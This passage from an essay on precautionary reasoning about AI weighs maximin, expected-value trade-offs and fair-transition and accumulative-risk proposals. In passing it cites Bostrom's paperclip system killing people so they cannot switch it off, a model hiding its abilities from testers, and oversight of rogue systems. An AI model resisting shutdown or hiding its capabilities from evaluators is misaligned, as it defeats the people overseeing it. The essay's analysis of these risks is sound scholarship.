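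Critics such as the lawyer John McGinnis argue that regulation fails a cost-benefit test because the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio declaration asks only for "cost-effective" measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of protection. But someone still has to choose that level. For support, Druzin and colleagues cite Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong precaution, whose 2005 "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" allows a large margin of safety against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities.

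### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

The decision rule closest to this idea is maximin. Let u(a, s) be the value of choosing option a if the world turns out to be in state s. Maximin chooses the option with the highest minimum:

max over a of [ min over s of u(a, s) ]

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B because a slap is better than being shot. But someone who knew that A carried a one-in-ten-million chance of the bullet, and that B almost certainly meant the slap, might reasonably choose A.

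In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner therefore limits maximin to special cases. He takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
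- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

People could hardly accept human extinction, and any estimate of its probability is at best very unreliable. The dispute about AI is over the other two conditions. The requirement that a threat be realistic excludes invented disasters, but Sunstein points out that a person who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability, which the first condition seems to rule out. The conditions fit together better if "realistic" means that there is evidence of how the harm could happen, since a regulator can have such evidence without being able to put a number on the probability.

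The condition about gains is harder to meet. Gardiner thought that climate policy met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein doubts this, since much higher energy prices would probably increase poverty. He expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His example of genetically modified food shows why it matters who would lose these gains. If regulators keep a new crop off the market, a rich shopper loses little, but people in extreme deprivation may lose a cheap source of nutrition. Similarly, the medical advances that more capable AI could bring may matter far more to a patient with an untreatable disease than to a healthy person. A regulator who consulted only people with comfortable lives would be too quick to conclude that the condition was met.

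According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently. On his reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction may well be one of them, but then any realistic chance of extinction, however small, would outweigh the patient's cure. A more modest way to meet the condition is to choose a less restrictive precaution. Testing a model for three months before release gives up much less than banning it.

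*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, doubts that any single principle captures what people mean by precaution. It argues that a handful of navigation practices, taken together, match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle, and that nobody can rank these practices by strength.

Maximin can also reject a precaution because the precaution might fail, a defect that its supporters in the AI debate rarely mention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The lake's death has a value of −12, and the iron's harm to animals drinking the water has a value of −5.

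| Option | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst result of adding iron is a dead lake and sick animals. Another rule, minimax regret, considers how far each choice could fall short of the other in the same circumstances, and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smaller. That shortfall is 5 points for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule favours adding iron.

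If the worst outcome is extinction, a safety programme that might fail has the same worst outcome as no programme. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer the programme, even if the programme would make extinction much less likely. The rule supports only precautions that eliminate the worst case, and few proposals for AI are certain to do that.

### Sunstein's later doubts

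Sunstein defends maximin against two objections. Some economists object that only a person with unlimited aversion to risk would use it. He answers that this assumes people know the probabilities, which they do not under deep uncertainty. Others, including Milton Friedman, deny that deep uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to events. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this does not mean that the dogs know the odds.

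Sunstein takes other objections more seriously. One is that the advice to remove the worst case is trivial when doing so costs almost nothing, and in real disputes it usually costs a great deal. Another is that regulators are rarely in total ignorance. They may be able to say that a catastrophe has a probability between 1 and 5 per cent, and some measures are worth taking at any figure in that range. In Sunstein's example, a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting, because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds the cost.

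In his most damaging case, a society faces a long list of potential catastrophes with unknown probabilities and an equally long list of dangers that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Under maximin, the society must spend heavily on every potential catastrophe. Removing even one might leave it no money for the dangers that are almost certain to occur. An AI regulator is in a similar position when it can see wrongful accusations happening now and has been told about several ways AI might end civilisation.

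Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society would lose by guarding against it. Rough answers to both questions are often possible without probabilities. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. If society ends up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". Like McKinnon's argument for climate precautions, this position is easier to accept if the burden doesn't fall on people who are already vulnerable.

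### Eight thousand expected lives

Price's rule is that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. This suggests comparing expected values instead of worst cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a government can afford only one of two programmes. A health programme would save 8,000 people now, and a safety programme would reduce the probability of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, and a millionth of 8 billion is 8,000, so the two programmes save the same expected number of lives.

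The equality holds only for that figure. The table shows what happens if the safety programme is a thousand times more or less effective, and if the government also counts 8 trillion future people, a thousand for each person alive today.

| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved, people alive today | Expected lives saved, with 8 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 8 million | About 8 billion |
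| One in a million | 8,000 | About 8 million |
| One in a billion | 8 | About 8,000 |

If the government counts only people alive today, the safety programme is a thousand times better than the health programme in the top row and a thousand times worse in the bottom row. Nobody can establish which row is right, because that requires knowing how likely developers are to build a dangerous system, how likely the programme is to catch it, and how likely the system would otherwise be to kill everyone. If each of these three estimates is off by a factor of ten, the combined error can reach a factor of a thousand, enough to reverse the verdict. The true figure could be higher or lower than one in a million, so this uncertainty does not favour the health programme by default.

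Counting future people lowers the break-even probability from one in a million to about one in a billion. This does not make the verdict more secure, because an analyst who cannot tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion cannot tell one in a billion from one in a trillion either. It also assumes that people who survive this danger will survive all the others for long enough to have those descendants, and that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. The second assumption is a moral claim that many people reject.

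A government can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing measures that would be worthwhile even if the catastrophe never came. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by the economists Chisholm and Clarke, who call these "dual purpose" policies and give the example of a measure against climate change that also solves a local environmental problem. For AI, a duty to report serious failures might expose both a biased benefits system and an early sign of deception in a new model. Such measures won't cover everything, because some tests for loss of control help nobody today.

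### Worst worlds and worst-off people

The two programmes can save the same expected number of lives and still protect different people. Suppose 800,000 very poor people each have a one in 100 chance of dying this year for lack of care, and the health programme removes that danger, saving 8,000 of them. The safety programme removes a one in a million chance of extinction.

Maximin over possible worlds compares the worst possible future under each programme. The worst under the health programme is extinction, while the worst under the safety programme is that thousands of poor people die but humanity survives. The rule therefore selects the safety programme.

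Maximin over persons instead compares the prospects of whoever is worst off. The safety programme lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million, so a person in the poor group still has a one in 100 chance of dying. The health programme removes nearly all of that risk, so this rule favours it. Rawls's difference principle similarly permits inequalities only if they benefit the least well-off. A government that says it is protecting people from the worst could therefore be describing either policy.

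The choice of the safety programme also depends on the programme eliminating the risk of extinction entirely. If it only halved the risk, from two in a million to one in a million, it would save the same 8,000 expected lives. But extinction would remain possible, so maximin over worlds would no longer favour the programme.

Combining the two rules by protecting the worst-off person in the worst possible world would nearly always give priority to preventing extinction, because everyone in that world is dead and few outcomes are worse for a person. Precaution against catastrophe would then override justice-centred precaution. Justice-centred precaution needs to consider people's prospects across possible futures, or their position in existing society, rather than only their fate in the worst future.

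*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) treats the difference principle and the precautionary principle as parallel, and argues that both are better supported by avoidance of risk than by aversion to unknown probabilities. If that is right, people may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds, so a precautionary argument doesn't require the odds to be unknown. The same reasoning supports milder versions of the argument, which give the worst case more weight than other cases but still count those cases.

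Some evidence suggests that ordinary people prefer a mixture. Sunstein cites experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which participants chose a principle for distributing goods. Most rejected both the difference principle and simply maximizing the average, preferring to raise the average as far as possible while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. An AI regulator could do something similar by reserving enough inspectors to keep welfare and hiring systems at an acceptable standard and using the rest where they would most reduce expected harm. The experiments were about distributing goods, not about extinction, so they offer only loose support for this arrangement.

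### Munthe's black hole

A guaranteed minimum is one answer to a problem that *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) describes. Decision-makers never have complete knowledge, and they usually stop investigating when reaching a decision matters more than further certainty. With an existential risk, nothing seems to matter more than further certainty, because everything could be lost. There is always another study to do or safeguard to test, so each existential risk seems to justify spending all available resources on it, like a black hole that swallows whatever comes near.

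Munthe compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should worship God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice. He asks why advocates of work on existential risk, if they accept that reasoning, are not all attending mass. The mathematician Olle Häggström has replied that many religions make incompatible demands, so the wager supports none of them. Munthe answers that people can also imagine many different existential risks. Häggström adds that the evidence for those risks is better than the evidence for damnation, and that he wants only moderate efforts against them. Munthe objects that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary, and that someone who thinks the stakes are nearly unlimited has to explain why the effort should be moderate.

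He seems too quick to dismiss diminishing returns. A stake of 8 billion lives is enormous but finite. Suppose the first $100 million spent on safety cuts the probability of extinction by one in a million, and the tenth $100 million cuts it by one in a billion. The tenth payment saves eight expected lives, and a government can easily find a better use for the money. Unlimited spending is justified only if the stake is effectively infinite, or if the rule forbids any trade between extinction and other harms. But a government can't use diminishing returns to decide exactly where to stop, because it doesn't know how much each payment reduces the risk.

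Munthe's own solutions limit what he calls the "price of precaution", which includes money, delay, lost benefits and any risks that the precautions create. One solution is to find an option that is "good enough". For example, decision-makers might have ten options for a new technology, from using it immediately (option 0) to never using it (option 9), with more investigation at each step in between. If option 5 is good enough, options 1 to 4 are irresponsible because they investigate too little, and options 6 to 9 become increasingly hard to justify because their price of precaution is too high. After option 5, the decision-makers must decide with the evidence they have.

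The argument then depends on what counts as good enough. Munthe considers defining it as a compromise within the range of options, but an existential risk would pull any such compromise towards the extreme. He prefers an absolute standard, under which humanity need not give up work on clean drinking water or antibiotic resistance to prepare for an escape from meteorites. He admits he has not worked out what that standard is.

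His examples suggest setting the standard partly by what society must not sacrifice. For AI, this might mean that safety work could take money from new consumer products but not from the inspection of welfare systems. Such a limit would keep vulnerable people from losing protection to fund other people's safety. It would be less helpful in judging whether a dangerous model had been tested enough, because a year of tests might leave every welfare inspector in place and still not show whether the model was safe to release.

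Munthe's other solution is to fix the limits of a project before it begins. He argues that people are reluctant to start a vast and vague task, and equally reluctant to stop once they have started. A plan with conditional end points and exit points would help with both problems. These points may be somewhat arbitrary, since they only need to work reasonably well. The 2023 pause letter would not have met this requirement, because it asked for a pause of "at least six months" without setting a maximum.

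Munthe considers this solution slightly more promising, and it is easier to use. A regulator could lend five welfare inspectors for two years to a team that tests frontier models, and return them unless the tests had found a specified sign of danger. The people who depended on those inspectors would know how long they would be without that protection and what would justify extending the loan. But Munthe offers little evidence for his psychological claims beyond trusting readers to recognise examples around them. An exit point also works only if the tests can detect the danger. If a model can hide its abilities from its testers, two years without a warning would show little. The inspectors might then return to their old work when they were most needed for testing.

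## The proposal for a fair transition in the Journal of Medical Ethics

Munthe leaves open what society must never sacrifice for precaution. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) start with the people most likely to lose out. In *AI and the falling sky*, they argue that talk of extinction has pushed other moral questions out of the AI debate, and they want societies that adopt AI to take special care of groups that are already disadvantaged.

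They ask readers to take existential risk seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns", including when the risk comes from an AI system able to wipe out humanity. They reject considering that risk in isolation.

The paper opens with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare concludes that the earth is ending, and the other animals join it in a stampede. A lion stops them just before they run into the sea. The tale is a fair reminder that false alarms can kill, but the lion could see that the earth was not ending, and nobody can yet be as sure about AI.

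### Who speaks for all humanity

The philosopher William MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, including future ones, and to consider what they would then want people to do now. He regards this as the standpoint of all humanity. Jecker and colleagues object that those who claim to speak from it are an unusually narrow group. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A magazine profile described its typical member as a white male graduate in his twenties from North America or Europe. A 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines found that more than a third came from the United States and Britain, while African and South American countries were not represented.

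A narrow group can miss risks that its members never face. In *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the University of Washington's press release about the paper, Jecker points out that most people in the technology industry don't have to worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole. This is a matter of epistemic justice and a good reason to consult more people, but it doesn't show that the narrow group is wrong about extinction, which also threatens the people it didn't consult.

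Jecker also thinks that technology leaders should not lead public debates on ethics, because they lack training and have a conflict of interest. But conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. According to the same press release, she praised a partnership between her own university and one in Japan, with investment from Amazon and Nvidia, as a good direction for discussing AI. The partnership may do valuable work, but a rule against conflicts of interest would have to cover universities that take the industry's money.

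### What the debate leaves out

Jecker and colleagues list five present harms: algorithmic bias, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender.

Some people lose out because AI systems have no data about them. In 2018 the World Economic Forum reported that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds. In Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people lacked internet access, the average household generated none. A medical system trained on American data may work badly for a Mozambican patient, or never reach her. She would probably not appear in a register of AI incidents, because nobody has accused her of fraud or refused her a loan.

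Jecker and colleagues also criticise the neglect of existential risks that don't come from AI, such as nuclear weapons, drug-resistant infections and climate change. They assume, without giving estimates, that these are at least as likely as AI to become existential, and they think it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about the others. Even if the assumption is correct, a government could fix the inconsistency by doing more about the other risks rather than less about AI. Their suggestion to look for policies that reduce several of these risks at once is more useful to a regulator with a fixed budget.

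Precaution can also delay benefits. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of proteins accurately, which may speed up drug discovery, and researchers using AI found new antibiotics in 2020 and 2023. Jecker and colleagues consider large benefits at least as likely as existential catastrophe. That seems right for a new antibiotic, but the size of the outcomes matters too, and extinction would be a far larger loss than one antibiotic would be a gain. They add that it may be impossible in practice to tell which research is risky. The 2023 pause letter used a crude test. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would not have affected protein research.

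### Building fairness into the transition

Jecker and colleagues want societies to distribute the risks and benefits of AI fairly while adopting it. Their reason for not waiting is partly precautionary. They argue that AI's encroachment on human creative work would be hard to reverse, so a society that values such work has to protect it in advance. The same reasoning applies to welfare systems, since the Dutch repayment rules stayed in force for years after officials warned about them.

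In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post about the paper, Jecker and colleagues describe what a just transition would involve. Developers would make automated decisions fairer and more transparent. The economy would become less "extractive", meaning less dependent on taking data from people's bodies, art and movements. Companies would be accountable to the people affected, and communities that experience the harms directly would help find remedies. Jecker and colleagues also want everyone now alive to be able to lead a minimally good life, a goal much wider than AI policy.

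These aims don't determine what is fair in a particular case. Suppose a hospital's doctors detect 65 per cent of cancers in every group of patients. A new AI system would detect 90 per cent in a group with plenty of medical data and 70 per cent in a group with little. If the hospital waits until the system works equally well for both groups, it will miss cancers in both that the system would have detected. If it uses the system immediately, both groups gain, but a gap of 20 points opens between them. It could also use the system immediately and offer the second group extra scans. This third choice best fits the idea of a fair transition, but the paper has no rule for deciding who should fund the scans.

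### Longtermism and people who never exist

Much of the paper argues against longtermism. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile article in the journal Radical Philosophy, traces the term to MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord. MacAskill defines it as the idea that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". This mild version allows for other priorities, but a stronger one puts the needs of future people ahead of present needs, because future people may vastly outnumber everyone now alive. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* that, taken to its extreme, longtermism could permit serious harm to people today for the sake of people who might exist later.

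The research centre global dis:connect quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion human lives. The reduction is 10⁻²⁰ as a probability and the value is 10²⁰ lives, so the calculation requires an expected future population of about 10⁴⁰. With that many lives at stake, no programme for people alive today could outweigh even that tiny reduction in risk.

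Jecker and colleagues object that such reasoning can justify sacrificing the rights of present people. They add that MacAskill himself concedes it would move resources away from the global poor. They also reject his comparison of longtermists with abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thank. Those reformers fought injustices of their own time, whereas longtermists would be saving distant people from never being born, and Jecker and colleagues hold that never being born wrongs no one.

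Many philosophers would accept this last claim, but it doesn't undermine most of the case for preventing extinction. Extinction caused by AI would kill about eight billion existing people, wronging each of them in the ordinary sense. The claim also doesn't apply to an existential catastrophe that humanity survives, because people would still be born, but into terrible conditions.

An outcome can also be bad without wronging anyone. A couple who decide not to have children do not wrong any child, but they could still think it a great loss if nobody could ever have children again. *Ethics of existential risk*, an online reference article, lists Ord's five foundations for reducing existential risk, only one of which is concern for the future. The others are the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation and humanity's possible cosmic significance. Someone could therefore want humanity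 to survive so that it can continue the work of earlier generations, without appealing to the interests of unborn people.

Jecker and colleagues themselves cite one of these other views, the philosopher Behrens's account of a sense of community in African thought that spans past, present and future generations. They use it to question the impartial calculations of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most well-being. They suggest that the ethic of ubuntu permits some partiality towards people now alive. But a community that includes future generations also has a reason to continue existing.

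The objection does limit how much extinction can count for. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes "equivalence" views, on which the deaths of eight billion people are equally bad whether or not they end the species, from "further-loss" views, on which the end of the species adds to the badness of the deaths. Someone who holds an equivalence view and counts only lives would give extinction a weight of 8 billion instead of 10⁴⁰, a reduction by a factor of about 10³⁰. Preventing extinction could still deserve a great deal of money, but a health programme for poor people could now compete for it.

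A more practical doubt is whether longtermism could ever become popular. Jecker and colleagues criticise Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu for proposing that biomedical treatment might one day make people care more about distant generations. They object that somebody would have to decide whose morals needed improving. In *On the Prospects of Longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu doubt that longtermist values will last while people still favour themselves and those close to them. Policies that also protect voters and their children may therefore be easier to sustain than policies that only benefit people thousands of years from now.

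### One hazard and two groups

Jecker and colleagues recommend a formula from hazard analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The proposal applies the distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability to existential risk from AI. A culture of safety among developers reduces the hazard, building safety in from the start reduces exposure, and preparing for crises reduces vulnerability. The proposal doesn't cover what this distinction implies for different groups, although the distinction fits well with its focus on disadvantage.

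Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that an AI system runs a region's benefit payments and has a 0.1 chance of failing for a month in any year. In one group, half the people depend on the payments, and one in five of those who do would lose their home or go hungry if the money stopped. In a poorer group, nine in ten depend on the payments, and six in ten of those would suffer such a loss. For a member of each group, the yearly risk of severe loss is:

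- First group: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01
- Poorer group: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054

Both groups face the same hazard, but the risk is 5.4 times higher in the poorer group. Suppose the government sets up an emergency fund that lowers the poorer group's vulnerability from 0.6 to 0.2. The table shows the results if the chance of failure is 0.1, and if it is much lower or higher.

| Yearly chance of failure | Risk, first group | Risk, poorer group | Risk, poorer group with fund |
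|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0054 | 0.0018 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.162 | 0.054 |

The poorer group has 5.4 times the risk in every row, and the fund always removes two-thirds of that risk. This helps when the hazard is poorly understood, because the government can work out who needs help most without knowing how likely the failure is. It doesn't need to know the cause either, since the fund pays out whether a software error or a cyberattack stopped the payments.

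The government can't work out whether the fund is worth its cost. If the poorer group has 10,000 members, the fund prevents 36 severe losses a year in the top row and 1,080 in the bottom row. The formula also treats its three factors as independent, which they may not be. If the fund made officials careless about testing and the chance of failure doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the poorer group's risk would still be lower than before, at 0.036, but the first group's risk would double.

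Reducing vulnerability doesn't help against a hazard that would overwhelm everyone. If an AI system were able and disposed to kill all humans, exposure and vulnerability would both be 1 for both groups. With a hazard of 0.1, everyone's risk would be 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, and no emergency fund would lower it. The risk would fall only if people became less likely to build such a system or to lose control of it. In other catastrophes, reducing vulnerability would give partial protection. If someone used AI to design a virus, masks and well-staffed hospitals could save many lives, and the people with the worst access to health care would have the most to gain.

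### Read's second-order principle

The philosopher Rupert Read wants societies to avoid creating such hazards at all. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he proposes a "second-order" precautionary principle, under which societies would reduce their future exposure to dangerous uncertainty so that they need the ordinary principle less often. He expects that need to shrink gradually if they follow it.

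In practice, this means keeping the possible damage small. Read wants technologies that could spread by themselves to be tested for a long time in closed conditions, and others that could do great harm in wide use to be introduced slowly and on a small scale. His example is refrigeration. Manufacturers used coolants that damaged the ozone layer, but there was time to stop. He argues that if they had chosen bromine instead, the damage could have ended civilisation before anyone could respond. A benefits office could apply the principle by introducing new software in one town and keeping enough caseworkers to take over if it failed. This would limit exposure both to a system that escaped control and to one that made false accusations.

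Read makes the stronger claim that the less anyone can calculate a threat, the more urgent it is to act, because the worst case may be worse than people suppose. He answers the worry about invented threats with Wittgenstein's point that doubt needs grounds, so nobody has to guard against a revengeful Giant Pumpkin. No formula separates mad threats from credible ones, so people have to use judgement. That is reasonable when a threat is plainly absurd, but it doesn't help much with AI, where competent people disagree about which threats are credible.

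Read's claim about urgency, like Gardiner's case for maximin, depends on the risk offering little benefit. He calls the harms from lost economic growth comparatively trivial, but they are more serious for a family without electricity. The "serious slowing" of technological progress he wants could also delay new antibiotics, and Jecker and colleagues would have to ask who would suffer from the delay. A fair version of Read's principle might slow the development of systems that could do the most damage while letting narrow medical research continue.

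Read worries little about a "robot apocalypse". He expects either a deliberate reduction in high-technology living or a climate collapse to remove the conditions for very powerful AI before it becomes dangerous, so climate policy would deal with both threats. The argument depends on this timing, because climate policy that takes decades would come too late if developers could lose control of an AI system within a few years.

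### The commentaries and the reply

The journal reprinted the paper in December 2024 with commentaries, including the one by Law and colleagues. Law and colleagues propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that would consider present needs and future risks together and draw on a range of ethical traditions. This avoids the extreme conclusions of strong longtermism and gives future people a standing that Jecker and colleagues' point about non-existence could seem to deny them. But it is hard to see how it would settle a dispute over a fixed budget, since one tradition may favour funding clinics and another may favour AI safety research.

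Another commentary accepts much of the paper's analysis but disagrees about what attention achieves. It argues that existential risk dominates public discussion but does not receive proportionate money or practical effort, so warnings about it often serve only as a cautionary note. It concludes that advocates should use this attention to bring people to AI ethics as a whole. This usefully corrects the distraction argument and may also be good tactics. A legislator who calls a hearing about extinction could be persuaded to hear from people wrongly accused by a benefits system. But the tactic could backfire if legislators passed a law on frontier models and then decided that they had dealt with AI.

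Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, sides with the paper. She argues that longtermists let abstract and uncertain benefits for an unlimited number of people outweigh concrete harms to people alive today, and that this often serves their own status, power and profits. Her objection, like AlgorithmWatch's, has little force against someone who fears what a catastrophe would do to people alive today.

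Jecker and colleagues answered the commentaries in the same issue with *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024). The title repeats the original paper's main complaint, but the paper's position is less one-sided. Vardit Ravitsky, one of the five co-authors, has since worked directly on existential risk. She introduced a special journal issue, *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (2025), with the philosopher Peter Singer and others.

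*Existential Health Care Ethics* (Kellis, 2025) introduces an issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics on whether clinicians have special obligations to ensure humanity's survival, and whether these would conflict with traditional professional codes. A hospital would face that conflict if it moved its infectious disease specialists from the wards to planning for an engineered pandemic. Patients on the wards would be harmed first, and most of the harm would fall on those who couldn't afford to see another specialist.

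## The proposal to count accumulating harm as catastrophic risk

Jecker and colleagues want societies to consider present harms alongside existential risk, but they treat the two as separate problems. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms may accumulate into an existential risk. Enough fraud, job losses and surveillance could weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived destroys it. If she is right, correcting a harmful AI system may also help prevent a catastrophe, and regulators would less often have to choose between reducing present harms and guarding against future ones.

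### How small harms could lead to collapse

Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is Bostrom's superintelligent system, which is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so that they can't switch it off, and turns everything within reach into paperclips. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually reduce a society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

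Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which leaves out the accumulative route. But he also uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes such a catastrophe more likely without being one. A war, for example, may push countries to develop deadlier weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), applied that idea to existing AI. Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that accumulated harms can cause the catastrophe without any superintelligent system.

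Her causal account has four steps:

1. Several AI systems each cause a local disruption, such as an error in automated trading.
2. The disruptions spread through whatever is connected to them, as the failure of one power station can overload others.
3. They make one another worse. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.
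4. Society becomes less and less able to correct itself. Past a tipping point, even a modest shock can cause sudden and lasting change.

She illustrates this with a "perfect storm" in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust prevents people from restoring order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

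The scenario is a poor test of the idea because its trigger is so large. Blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the earlier harms caused. The scenario also includes small laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens, which might cause a decisive catastrophe by themselves.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread around the world, but it didn't cause the permanent collapse that her hypothesis requires. The argument is more convincing as a claim about catastrophic risk, which need not involve permanent collapse, and she allows for that weaker version.

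### What resilience is worth

A toy case shows how much resilience could matter. All its figures are invented. A society has a 2 per cent chance each year of a severe shock, such as a long national blackout. While its institutions are strong, 1 per cent of such shocks turn into collapse. After years of fraud, unemployment and distrust, 5 per cent do. The yearly chance of collapse, p, is then:

- Strong institutions: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002
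- Weakened institutions: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

The chance of at least one collapse in 50 years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. The table shows the result and how it changes if the government halves the chance of a shock.

| Yearly chance of a shock | Collapse within 50 years, strong institutions | Collapse within 50 years, weakened institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

In the weakened society, halving the chance of a shock reduces the risk of collapse from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent, while restoring the institutions reduces it to 1 per cent. Protecting resilience therefore counts as precaution against catastrophe, even if the government can't predict the shock.

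But the two societies would be hard to tell apart. Each has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without a severe shock, and even the weakened one has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding collapse. A long record of stability therefore gives almost no evidence that institutions are sound.

Resilience may also make other safeguards easier to use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that containing a rogue AI system might require governments to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure. They are more likely to take that step if society can survive the shutdown. A hospital that can run for a week on paper records protects its patients during an ordinary software failure and also makes an emergency shutdown less dangerous. The paper calls such measures "highly tractable" compared with slowing AI development, which is politically contentious. That claim is more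 plausible for paper records than for public trust, which agencies cannot buy.

### Four barriers against catastrophe

The toy case covers only collapse that follows a shock. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a broader model of existential risk, although they built it with very powerful AI systems in mind. Most writers on the subject describe how AI might destroy humanity. These three philosophers ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and identify four barriers:

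- **Technical plateau.** AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity because the science is too hard. Recent progress, and the money and talent going into AI, count against this.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI dangerously powerful. The whole world would have to agree, although each country would gain from continuing.
- **Alignment.** Powerful systems emerge, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity. Competition for resources and human attempts to control the systems could still cause conflict.
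- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Over the thousands of years that the model covers, small chances of failure add up.

Humanity survives if at least one barrier holds, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. If t, c, a and o are the chances that each barrier holds, then:

P(catastrophe) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Each chance after the first assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. This matters because one cause can defeat several barriers. A commercial race that prevents a ban might also leave companies too little time for oversight, so oversight would be less reliable in the cases where humanity needed it.

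If each of the four barriers has a 0.5 chance of holding, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 0.9 chance, the probability falls to one in 10,000, and at 0.1 it rises to about 66 per cent. The model therefore can't establish how likely catastrophe is. It is partly meant to shift the burden of proof, because anyone who considers the risk negligible has to explain which barriers will hold and why they are so confident.

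### How accumulating harm complicates the model

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh welcomes this approach but questions several of its premises, starting with its definition of existential catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy. Vredenburgh would add a future in which people survive but nearly all have terrible lives, perhaps because AI systems have taken most of the resources.

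In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their definition left this out but doubt that such a future is likely. They find it hard to see why people would remain badly off if humans control AI or coexist with it peacefully. If AI systems control humans and compete with them for resources, extinction seems more likely than permanent poverty. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne overlook how people treat one another. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, a handful of companies control the most capable AI and most people gain little from it.

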